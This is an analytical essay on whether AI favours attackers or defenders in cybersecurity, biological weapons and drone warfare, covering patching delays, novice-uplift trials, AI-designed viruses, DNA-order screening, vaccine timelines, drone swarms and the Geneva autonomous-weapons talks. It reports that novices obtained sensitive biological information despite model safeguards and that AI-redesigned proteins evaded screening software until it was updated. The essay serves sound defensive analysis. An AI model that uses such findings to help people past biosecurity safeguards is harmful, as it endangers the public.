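Installing fixes may be the weakest step. In Verizon's study of more than 22,000 breaches, intruders most often got in by exploiting a vulnerability, which happened in 31% of cases. According to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of exploited ones, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43 (Tenable, 2026).

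An organisation that took 43 days to patch the BeyondTrust flaw would have been exposed to a known attack for 39 of them. If AI had helped someone find the flaw and write the patch in an hour, that exposure would have been no shorter. It might even have started sooner, because the patch would have given attackers a clue to the flaw.

Organisations can fall behind on updates without being careless. They have more to install than before, and an update that breaks a factory's control system can cost more than most attacks. Some suppliers and governments are trying to speed up the process. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI finds so many flaws (Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026)), although faster releases help only the customers who can keep up with them. The US government's cybersecurity agency now recommends installing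 some urgent fixes within three days.

Organisations that are slow to install security updates also endanger others. Intruders can use one company's network to reach its customers, and a ransom one victim pays can fund attacks on more victims. A country's security therefore depends more on whether its water companies and clinics install these updates at all than on how well its best banks use AI.

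### An advantage for attackers now and perhaps for defenders later

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, expects AI to favour attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the number of steps it takes to find a flaw, write an attack or deceive an employee. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems without breaking them, and this work is harder to speed up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has also warned that AI could tip the balance towards attackers.

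The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to protect them. Security improved only after serious incidents led to safer programming, reporting rules and insurance. This precedent is mildly encouraging because defence partly caught up, but that took years, and societies now depend far more on computers.

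The main argument that AI will favour defenders in the long run is that they have access to their own systems, a point Kapoor and Narayanan also stress. With that access, defenders could use AI to find flaws, repair them and monitor their systems continuously instead of relying on occasional reviews. Cisco's researchers add that the amount of old code to search is limited, so they expect the surge in discovered flaws to level off. Garrity thinks that giving defenders better models already helps them more than it helps attackers, and that the dangers have been exaggerated so far.

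The optimists are mostly describing how flaws are found and the pessimists how organisations respond, so their views conflict less than they seem to. In the flaw-finding model from the discussion of countermeasures, more searching by both sides eventually helps defenders only if more than half of all computers are up to date. Verizon's figure of 26% measures something slightly different, but it gives little reason to think the world is close to that point. Installing updates automatically would probably do more to give defenders the advantage than another improvement in finding flaws.

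The National Academies think that limiting access to the strongest models can buy time but will not last. They also warn that there is no widely accepted measure of how well AI attacks or defends, so nobody can say with much confidence when the advantage will shift between attackers and defenders.

### How far this applies to physical weapons

Physical defences will probably be even harder to deploy than software fixes, because vaccines and interceptors also have to be made and transported. Nobody can remove the human lung's vulnerability to chlorine the way a programmer can permanently remove a flaw in software.

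Attackers also face more delays with missiles than with malicious software, because a missile designed with AI still has to be built and tested. The same six-month gap between closed and open models could therefore give defenders a longer head start against missiles, if they use the time.

Defenders of computer networks also get constant practice, because criminals attack the networks every day. Most of these attacks are survivable, and a company can often restore lost data from a backup. Defences against a new pathogen or a first strike on nuclear forces may get no comparable test before the attack they are meant to stop.

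## Biological weapons and the speed of countermeasures

A contagious pathogen copies itself, but a vaccine against it has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one dose at a time. Biological weapons could therefore give attackers a long head start, although several barriers have so far kept almost everyone from using them.

### What has limited biological weapons

| Barrier | Why it has mattered | What AI might change |
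| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The science is scattered and hard for outsiders to follow | Models can find, combine and explain it |
| Hands-on skill | Laboratory work often fails for reasons that no manual mentions | Models can give some practical advice |
| Materials | Suppliers and governments control some of what an attacker would need | Little, though suppliers may find new designs harder to recognise |
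| Testing | Nobody can be sure that a weapon works without trying it | Simulation might replace some tests |
| Control over effects | A contagious weapon can spread back to its users | Very little |

In the past these barriers were high even for well-funded groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attack apparently killed nobody. *Biosecurity 2026*, an annotated bibliography from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), summarises a count of terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. The 33 attacks killed nine people, injured 806 and made up 0.02% of all known terrorist attacks. Those totals are a poor guide to the risk from a contagious disease, since one successful attack could kill more people than all other terrorism combined.

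### Whether AI helps novices

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as the largest public trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stood in for skills a virologist needs. The trial gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without their usual biological safety filters.

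Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI users being about a quarter as likely to finish as the others to 2.6 times as likely. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range again included the possibility of no benefit. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

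AI made a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions experts had also answered. The groups were small, with 57 participants in all. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices used them badly. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

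A natural explanation for the apparent conflict between the two studies is that AI supplies knowledge, while the main obstacle is skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, measures skill for that reason. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a second explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND, they read the conversations from the 2025 trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The trial therefore probably understates what a novice could do with a current model, though nobody can say by how much without running it again.

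Some SecureBio scientists, including Mak, also think that too many people rely on inexperience as a safeguard. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that some forms of misuse would need only basic skills. Bengio and colleagues report that specialists still disagree about whether AI mainly makes novices capable or makes existing experts more efficient. The question is hard to study because realistic research on weapons work might itself break the law. Several AI companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 as a precaution because they could not rule out that the models would help novices, but this is not evidence that they would.

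### Viruses designed by AI

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute released *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, the first report of AI designing complete genomes for working viruses. *Science* published the work in August 2026. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers hope to use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

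Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that the models produced nearly 300 designs based on a well-studied natural virus. Sixteen worked, or about 5%, and some killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. This was a real advance, because a virus's genes have to work together and one bad change can disable the virus. But the researchers could find the 16 only by making the viruses and testing them in a laboratory. AI had sped up the design stage and left the other stages largely unchanged.

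The developers had also left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that one of the models did poorly when tested on proteins from viruses that infect humans. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, warn that further training could partly undo this protection, though they say it is unclear how easy that would be. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguards.

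In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who studies how viruses move between species, thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that once needed experts, though they still depend on the biological supply chain to make anything. Kaelber does not expect AI to invent a virus unlike any in nature soon. He therefore expects the near-term danger to look much like a natural pandemic, and thinks the best preparation is to be able to stop the kinds of virus that doctors already know.

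### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order are one checkpoint in the supply chain, because they can vet customers and compare orders with known dangerous sequences. This comparison could miss an AI-designed protein, which may do the same job as a natural one but have a quite different genetic sequence.

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that it had used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. It ran the variants through four screening programs, which missed many of them. The team privately told the software's makers about the problem and helped them improve the programs, which then caught, on average, about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

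The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites this study as evidence that screening has become insufficient, but doesn't mention that defenders mostly fixed the weakness with a software update. It also says the redesigned proteins kept their function, but the researchers made none of them and relied on computer predictions. The study is more encouraging than the report suggests, because it found the weakness before anyone is known to have used it, and the update took far less time than a new vaccine would.

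Screening helps only if suppliers do it. In July 2025 the White House proposed that institutions with federal research money be required to buy from companies that screen. In June 2026 an open letter signed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others still called for mandatory screening. Gavi adds that future programs may have to judge what a sequence would do, because a truly new design would not resemble anything on a list.

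### Doubts about new state programmes

Governments can overcome most of these barriers if they try, but Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argued in an October 2025 article that few will want to. As Graham and colleagues summarise the article, states have struggled to find a practical military use for biological weapons, and being associated with them is politically damaging. AI may lower some barriers, but the largest are in testing and delivery, which still happen in the physical world. Cross and Carus therefore expect no general arms race and would concentrate intelligence and defences on a few states that remain under suspicion. The US government believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and it has doubts about China's and Iran's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

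History mostly supports this argument, because advances in biology since the 1970s have not produced a rush of new programmes. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat is the major exception. The argument also does not cover governments that could use AI to improve an existing programme, or groups that want to cause as much death as possible and do not care whether a weapon is useful on a battlefield.

Cross has been more worried about China. In June 2025 he and Al Mauroni wrote that public evidence did not prove China had an offensive biological programme, but that China could quickly turn its large civilian biotechnology industry to offensive work. They advised Washington to assume that China could use limited biological effects in a regional crisis. The two articles are compatible, because a single capable state can be dangerous without an arms race.

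### The COVID-19 vaccine, stage by stage

COVID-19 is the best test of how quickly medicine can respond to a new pathogen. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had finalised the sequence for their vaccine. The United States authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

| Stage of the Moderna vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
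| --- | --- | --- |
| Settling the vaccine's sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking doses for the first volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparing the large one | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its first results | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Further safety data and official review | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |
| Total | | 342 |

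If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, the United States could have authorised it on 16 December instead of 18 December. Those two days understate how long the design took, because researchers had already spent years working out how to make vaccines against related viruses. Reported deaths worldwide had passed 1.6 million by mid-December.

Moderna's large COVID-19 vaccine trial took as long as it did partly because it had to wait for volunteers to fall ill. Half of the about 30,000 volunteers received the vaccine and the other half a placebo. The first results were based on 95 cases of COVID-19, of which 90 were in the placebo group. More volunteers, or trial sites where the disease was spreading faster, would have produced those cases sooner, but better analysis would not have.

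Governments saved a lot of time on manufacturing by paying for factories before they knew whether the Covid-19 vaccines worked, as the Manhattan Project's managers had done with their plants. Supplies still ran short. Pfizer halved its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because it had trouble getting raw materials. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

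### Progress towards a vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, proposed a goal of having a first vaccine authorised within 100 days of sequencing a new pathogen's genome. The G7 countries endorsed the goal that June. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that meeting it for COVID-19, with enough manufacturing capacity, would have prevented about eight million deaths.

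After the design of Moderna's vaccine was settled, the remaining work took 340 days. It would have had to be done in 98, about three and a half times as fast. CEPI's plan is to do much of the work in advance. Scientists would develop and test a prototype vaccine for each important family of viruses, so that a new member of the family would need only an adjustment. Hospitals would keep trial plans ready, and factories would be able to switch products. Regulators could first authorise limited use based on safety data and immune responses, before a large trial had finished. AI could be valuable in developing the prototypes, which still have to be designed and can be worked on without the time pressure of an epidemic.

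In the 2009 influenza pandemic, American regulators approved a vaccine about five months after doctors identified the new strain, because manufacturers only had to adapt one they already made. Even so, most doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. In early 2025, a trial of an experimental Ebola vaccine began four days after Uganda declared an outbreak of a form of the disease with no licensed vaccine, using doses already in the country. But that was only the start of a trial, and the disease was already known. No entirely new vaccine has come close to being authorised within 100 days. The shortest time remains the 326 days between the sequencing of the COVID-19 virus's genome and Britain's first authorisation of a vaccine.

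In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer had developed in record time, because it judged that they failed to protect against infections of the nose and throat. The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines prevented infection only partly and for a limited time, but they greatly reduced severe illness and death. Governments that want a vaccine in 100 days will need a method about as fast as mRNA.

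A steady supply of new threats would strain even a system that met the 100-day goal. If three new pathogens appeared every year and each vaccine took 342 days to authorise, the world would be waiting for an average of nearly three vaccines at any time. At 100 days each, it would be waiting for slightly less than one. People would still have to be vaccinated after authorisation, and the same laboratories and trial sites might have to work on several vaccines at once.

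### Defences that work against many pathogens

A vaccine protects against one pathogen or a few relatives, and developers can finish it only after someone has identified the pathogen. A filter removes particles from the air whatever they contain, so it would catch a new AI-designed virus or mirror bacteria. Such defences can be in place before an attack, so the response delay can in principle be zero.

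| Defence | How it works | Deployment in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respirators | Close-fitting masks filter the air that one person breathes | Routine in hospitals and some industries, unusual in daily life |
| Air cleaning | Ventilation and filters dilute or remove germs in a room | Ordinary technology, but few buildings run it at a level meant to stop an epidemic |
| Far-ultraviolet light | Lamps inactivate germs in the air at a wavelength that barely penetrates skin | On sale, but installed in few places |
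| Sequencing-based detection | Machines read all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to know what to look for | National and research programmes in a few countries |

If the air in a room mixes evenly and nothing else removes the germs, their concentration equals the number released per hour divided by the volume of clean air supplied per hour. Going from one air change an hour to five therefore cuts the concentration by 80%. In 2023 the American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for how much clean air buildings should provide during an outbreak, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it.

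Far-ultraviolet lamps could reduce airborne pathogens as much as a very powerful ventilation system, without new ducts. In room-sized test chambers, they have killed almost all airborne bacteria within minutes. There is much less evidence on how many infections they prevent in occupied buildings, and engineers have to limit the ozone the lamps produce.

None of these measures has to be perfect. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, three measures that each cut transmission by 15% would together lower that number to about 0.92, provided their effects are independent, and the epidemic would shrink because the number is below 1. If each person infected three others, the same measures would lower the number only to 1.84, which would slow the spread and leave more time for a vaccine.

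Early detection also gains time. If cases double every five days, health authorities that notice an outbreak 30 days sooner face one sixty-fourth as many cases. Britain's health security agency runs mSCAPE, a programme that analyses genetic material from samples to find and track emerging pathogens. Gavi notes that its designers did not have AI-made viruses in mind, but that it could detect a pathogen nobody had seen before.

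Protective equipment also has to exist before the outbreak. In early 2020 American officials thought a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion respirators in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1% of that. Reusable respirators would make stockpiles cheaper, since one can replace hundreds of disposable masks.

Natural disease alone may be reason enough to pay for these defences, even for a government that doubts the whole threat from AI. A World Bank chapter that Graham and colleagues summarise puts the chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at roughly 50% over 25 years, or nearly 3% a year. But clean indoor air does not protect against contaminated food or crop disease, and masks help only if people wear them.

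### Blocking individuals and deterring states

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, which has to be deterred. A state has its own laboratories and scientists, and it can train its own AI models.

Safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders both put obstacles in the way of individual attackers, who have to get past all of them. Open-weight tools weaken the safeguards on models. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and open to anyone. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND recommends nine measures in all.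 RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants tiered access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most open to misuse. She also thinks most of the dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed, which would leave time to build these defences.

Neither measure would do much to stop a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill and the materials, sent the contaminated letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

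Deterring a state by threatening punishment requires being able to identify the attacker, and a disease outbreak may not even be recognisable as an attack. Almost seven years after the first cases of COVID-19, experts still disagree about whether it began in a laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so investigators also have little routine evidence to compare an outbreak with. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the United States to invest in reference databases and AI tools that could help trace a pathogen's origin. Its other proposals include AI-assisted disease surveillance, faster development of treatments and vaccines, and adaptive screening of DNA orders. Mauroni and Cross add that threats of retaliation against a major nuclear power such as China may not be believable even when the culprit is known.

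The alternative is to limit what an attack can achieve, so that it isn't worth trying. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, builds its strategy on this idea and makes recommendations on continuous biological monitoring, tracing the source of an outbreak, readiness, and stronger supply chains. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) also argues for layers of defence, including the ability to respond quickly to outbreaks.

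This kind of deterrence depends on rivals being able to see that the defences work, so a plan on paper is not enough. It should have the most effect on a government that weighs what it could gain and lose from an attack, and the least on a group that would be satisfied with panic or any deaths at all. Clean air and fast vaccines would not stop such a group from trying, but they would limit the harm.

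## Drone swarms, autonomous weapons and the talks on limiting them

Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year, and their war keeps producing new types of drones and new defences against them while diplomats in Geneva discuss which attacks machines should be allowed to carry out. Gunners can shoot drones down, and unlike viruses, drones cannot copy themselves, so factories have to build each one.

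### What makes many drones a swarm

Drones form a swarm when they exchange information and divide the work among themselves, which lets one person direct many of them. In most drone attacks, each drone has its own pilot. A light show may use a thousand drones, but they aren't a swarm, because one computer works out every drone's path in advance.

Much of this coordination comes from simple rules. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds would flock realistically if each one avoided collisions, matched its neighbours' speed and direction, and steered towards the middle of the group. A military swarm also has to share out tasks, and one common method is an auction. When a drone spots something to inspect or attack, each member of the group estimates how long it would take to get there, and the one with the lowest estimate goes. If defenders shoot it down, the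 others hold another auction. The drones have to communicate to do this, so jamming can break up the group.

Swarming and choosing targets autonomously are separate capabilities. A swarm can fly itself while a person approves every attack, and a single drone can be an autonomous weapon if it chooses its own targets.

| What the drones do without a person | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Keep following a target that a pilot has picked, even if the radio link fails | In regular use in Ukraine |
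| Coordinate an attack in a small group | Some combat use in Ukraine |
| Coordinate in groups of a hundred or more | Demonstrations |
| Choose and attack people with no human decision | Reports, but no confirmed case |

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred attacks, usually with three drones at a time. In a 2016 demonstration, three American fighter jets released 103 small unarmed drones over California, and the drones flew in formation without a leader.

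In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones in Libya might have hunted retreating fighters without an operator's control. Swissinfo reports that in August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still could not confirm that anyone had used a fully autonomous weapon. Such use would be hard to prove, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its last attack.

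### One drone for every person on Earth

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that one large aircraft hangar could hold a lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. They conclude that someone might be able to build such a force quickly and in secret.

They allow for 10 billion drones, each in a box measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres. Their example of a hangar is 76 metres by 180 by 19, which comes to about 260,000 cubic metres. They give the volume of each box as 16 cubic centimetres, but it is 32, so the drones would need

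10¹⁰ × 32 cm³ = 320,000 m³

This is about a fifth more than the hangar holds. The mistake hardly matters, because drones for the world's population of about 8.3 billion would take up 266,000 cubic metres, and there are larger hangars.

Storage is the easy part, however. Suppose a drone weighs 10 grams and hovers on one rotor 4 centimetres across. The least power it needs is

P = √(W³ / 2ρA)

Here W is its weight (0.098 newtons), ρ is the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre) and A is the area the rotor sweeps (0.00126 square metres). The result is about 0.56 watts. Tiny rotors and motors waste more than half their power, so 1.5 watts is more realistic. A 3-gram battery storing half a watt-hour would then last 20 minutes. At 5 metres a second, the drone could fly 6 kilometres in still air, but it would make no progress against a gentle breeze of the same speed.

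Somebody would therefore have to carry the drones to within a few kilometres of their victims, everywhere people live. The drones would also have to find people indoors, using cameras and processors that drain the same small battery that keeps them flying, and a closed window would stop many of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a robot as evidence that agile drones can already be as small as a bumblebee, but that robot gets its electricity through a wire.

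Production would be just as difficult. Ukraine said it could build about 4 million drones in 2025, and building 8.3 billion at that rate would take some 2,000 years. Even an industry that matched the world's smartphone output, about 1.2 billion a year, would need seven years, and its orders for chips and batteries would be hard to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse envisage a much larger industry that doubles its output every few years or even every few months. Eleven doublings would raise production from 4 million a year to about 8 billion, which would take less than three years if output doubled every three months and 22 years if it doubled every two years.

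An attack on one city is easier to imagine, because a million of these drones would fit in a 20-foot shipping container, and one truck could bring them within range. The attackers would still need small drones that could find and kill people on their own, and nobody is known to have built any.

### The attack on Russia's bombers

Ukraine has already used trucks to overcome the short range of small drones. On 1 June 2025 its security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones smuggled into Russia. Agents hid the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, and truck drivers, who reportedly did not know what they were carrying, took the cabins close to the bases. The roofs then opened by remote control. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

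Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those. Even by the lower estimate, the loss was serious, because Russia no longer builds the types of bomber it lost. The bombers also belonged to Russia's nuclear forces, so the attack raised questions beyond the war in Ukraine.

Each drone in this attack had its own pilot, who steered it over Russia's mobile phone network, though people often describe the attack as a preview of drone swarms. Ukrainian officials said that software could guide a drone if it lost its signal. The operation took about 18 months to prepare, and much of that work was smuggling, which better AI would not have sped up much. But with reliable swarming software, a handful of people might have controlled all 117 drones, or a thousand.

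### The price of a drone and the price of stopping it

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the defender spends to stop a drone with what the attacker spent on it:

R = c / (p × d)

An interceptor costs c and hits with probability p, and the drone costs d. If the ratio c/(pd) is above 1, the defender spends more on average to shoot down a drone than the attacker spends on it.

Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it now builds itself. Estimates of its price vary, but $35,000 is common. The prices in the table are approximate and from 2025, and the chances of a hit are illustrative.

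| Interceptor | Price | Chance of a hit | Cost per drone stopped | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot missile (PAC-3 MSE) | $4 million | 90% | $4.4 million | 127 |
| Sidewinder missile from a fighter jet | $450,000 | 90% | $500,000 | 14 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | 50% | $5,000 | 0.14 |

Firing a $450,000 missile at a much cheaper drone is good value if it saves a power station. But defenders cannot fire one at every drone, and they usually run out of missiles before they run out of money. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine in 2025, while Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles. In January 2026 the company agreed with the Pentagon to raise production to 2,000 a year, which it expected to take seven years.

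Interceptor drones are much easier to make. Ukraine's defence ministry said its forces were receiving about 1,500 a day by January 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that it was much cheaper to build and operate a swarm than to protect against one. That was a fair description of defence with missiles, but it is less true now of defence against large, slow drones like the Shahed. The table leaves out the radars and crews that every defence needs, and nobody has yet shown a cheap way to intercept insect-sized drones.

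### Jammers, guns, interceptors and beams

Jamming was the first cheap defence to work on a large scale. A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals that the drone navigates by, and it can affect many drones at once. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. Ukraine had its own in large numbers by early 2025. The other way to avoid jamming is to let software finish the attack instead of a pilot, so jamming makes autonomous weapons more attractive to both armies.

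Gun defences went through a similar cycle. Russia first used Shahed drones against Ukraine in September 2022, and within months Ukrainian teams were shooting at them with machine guns mounted on pickup trucks. In 2025 Russia sent many of its drones too high for machine guns to reach. Ukraine began using interceptor drones on a large scale that year, almost three years after the first Shahed attacks, and Russia introduced faster, jet-powered drones that are harder to intercept.

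Lasers can burn through a drone or blind its camera, and the electricity for each shot costs a few dollars. Israel's armed forces received their first high-power Iron Beam laser in December 2025. But fog and dust weaken the beam, and a laser can attack only one target at a time. If a laser had a range of 3 kilometres and needed five seconds for each drone, it could destroy 12 in the minute that a group flying at 50 metres a second would take to reach it. A defender would need several such lasers to stop a swarm of 50.

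High-power microwaves suit this problem better, because they can disrupt the electronics of many drones at once. In a demonstration in August 2025, the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones with a single pulse, though this was a favourable test run by the maker. Microwave weapons also have a short range, and attackers will probably try to shield their drones' electronics, although shielding adds weight.

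### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons began unusually early. In 2013, years before armies fought with AI-guided drones, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss the subject. They had earlier used the convention to ban blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, after which the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts.

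*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) recounts that by 2019 the group had agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people, not machines, remain responsible for using them. Campaigners hoped that the 2021 review conference would start work on a treaty, but *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (Al Arabiya, 2021) reported that states agreed only to continue their discussions. In 2023 states gave the experts three years to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

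*Rolling text* (2025), from the expert group GGE on LAWS, provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. States argued at length over several of these words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on calling the weapons "lethal", while most states feared that this would exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted "identify" included so that the text would not cover guided missiles. According to Bruun and colleagues, these disputes were really about which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

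Support for negotiations still grew. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 such parties by August 2026, and more than 70 states in all. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In October, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

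The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and any decision needed the agreement of all 128 parties. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but an all-night session could not overcome Russia's objections. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The parties gave the experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework (Jurist, a legal news service, describing the conference's draft final document). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

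| Year | Attack | Defence | Diplomacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Russia starts using Shaheds against Ukraine | Ukraine mounts machine guns on trucks | Experts continue their discussions |
| 2023 | Both armies use small piloted drones in large numbers | Jamming spreads along the front | Experts receive a three-year mandate |
| 2024 | Russia introduces fibre-optic drones | Ukraine tests interceptor drones | Experts begin their draft |
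| 2025 | Ukraine attacks Russia's bombers; Russia adds jet-powered drones | Interceptor drones enter large-scale use | The General Assembly calls for the draft to be finished |
| 2026 | Anthropic reports that a Russian team is developing an autonomous armed swarm | Ukraine receives about 1,500 interceptor drones a day | Experts receive two more years |

If the experts finish on time, 15 years will have passed since the parties first agreed to talk. Historically, about half of first limits on a weapon came within 15 years of its first large-scale use by armies. For autonomous weapons, most of the delay came before such use, when a limit should have been easier to agree on.

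### What the main parties want

The United States prefers voluntary norms. It voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the one in 2025, a change that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration. Its support for voluntary norms also has limits. In early 2026 it declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI, as did China, Israel and Russia, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

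Russia maintains that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. At a UN debate in 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations prioritised human control but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

China's position is less clear. It abstained on the 2025 resolution, which 164 states supported and six opposed. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it described autonomous weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, able to learn by themselves, and impossible for a person to control or switch off once launched. Few armies would want such weapons, so China could support a ban on them without giving up much.

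European states are divided mainly over how fast to move and how strict to be. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among seven countries that wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year. France, Germany and Italy were among the 42 parties ready in 2025 to negotiate an instrument, but these parties did not specify its legal force. Those three and eight other European countries also argued that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. Poland abstained on the 2025 resolution.

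Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people and on those whose effects users cannot predict, and for limits on the rest. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

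### Whether a treaty would help

Supporters of a ban argue that a machine cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, a view summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Recognising a wounded soldier, whom the law protects, is harder still. Better software may weaken this argument, but it would not settle who is to blame when a drone kills the wrong person and its commander could not have foreseen the mistake.

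The danger of cheap mass attack may be a better reason for a treaty. Ukraine needed 117 pilots for 117 drones. If the law required a person to approve every target, the number of trained people would still limit the size of an attack. But the experts' draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which an officer might satisfy by approving an area and letting a thousand drones search it for targets. The phrase is popular partly because it doesn't settle whether that would be allowed.

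Opponents of new rules point out that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Releasing a million killer drones over a city would be a crime under any reading of these laws. But states disagree on the central question of whether the law requires human control in ordinary cases. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross think it already implies human control, while the United States regards control and judgment as useful guidance but not a legal requirement. Existing law also mostly governs how armies use weapons, so it does little to stop a company from selling an autonomous swarm to a militia.

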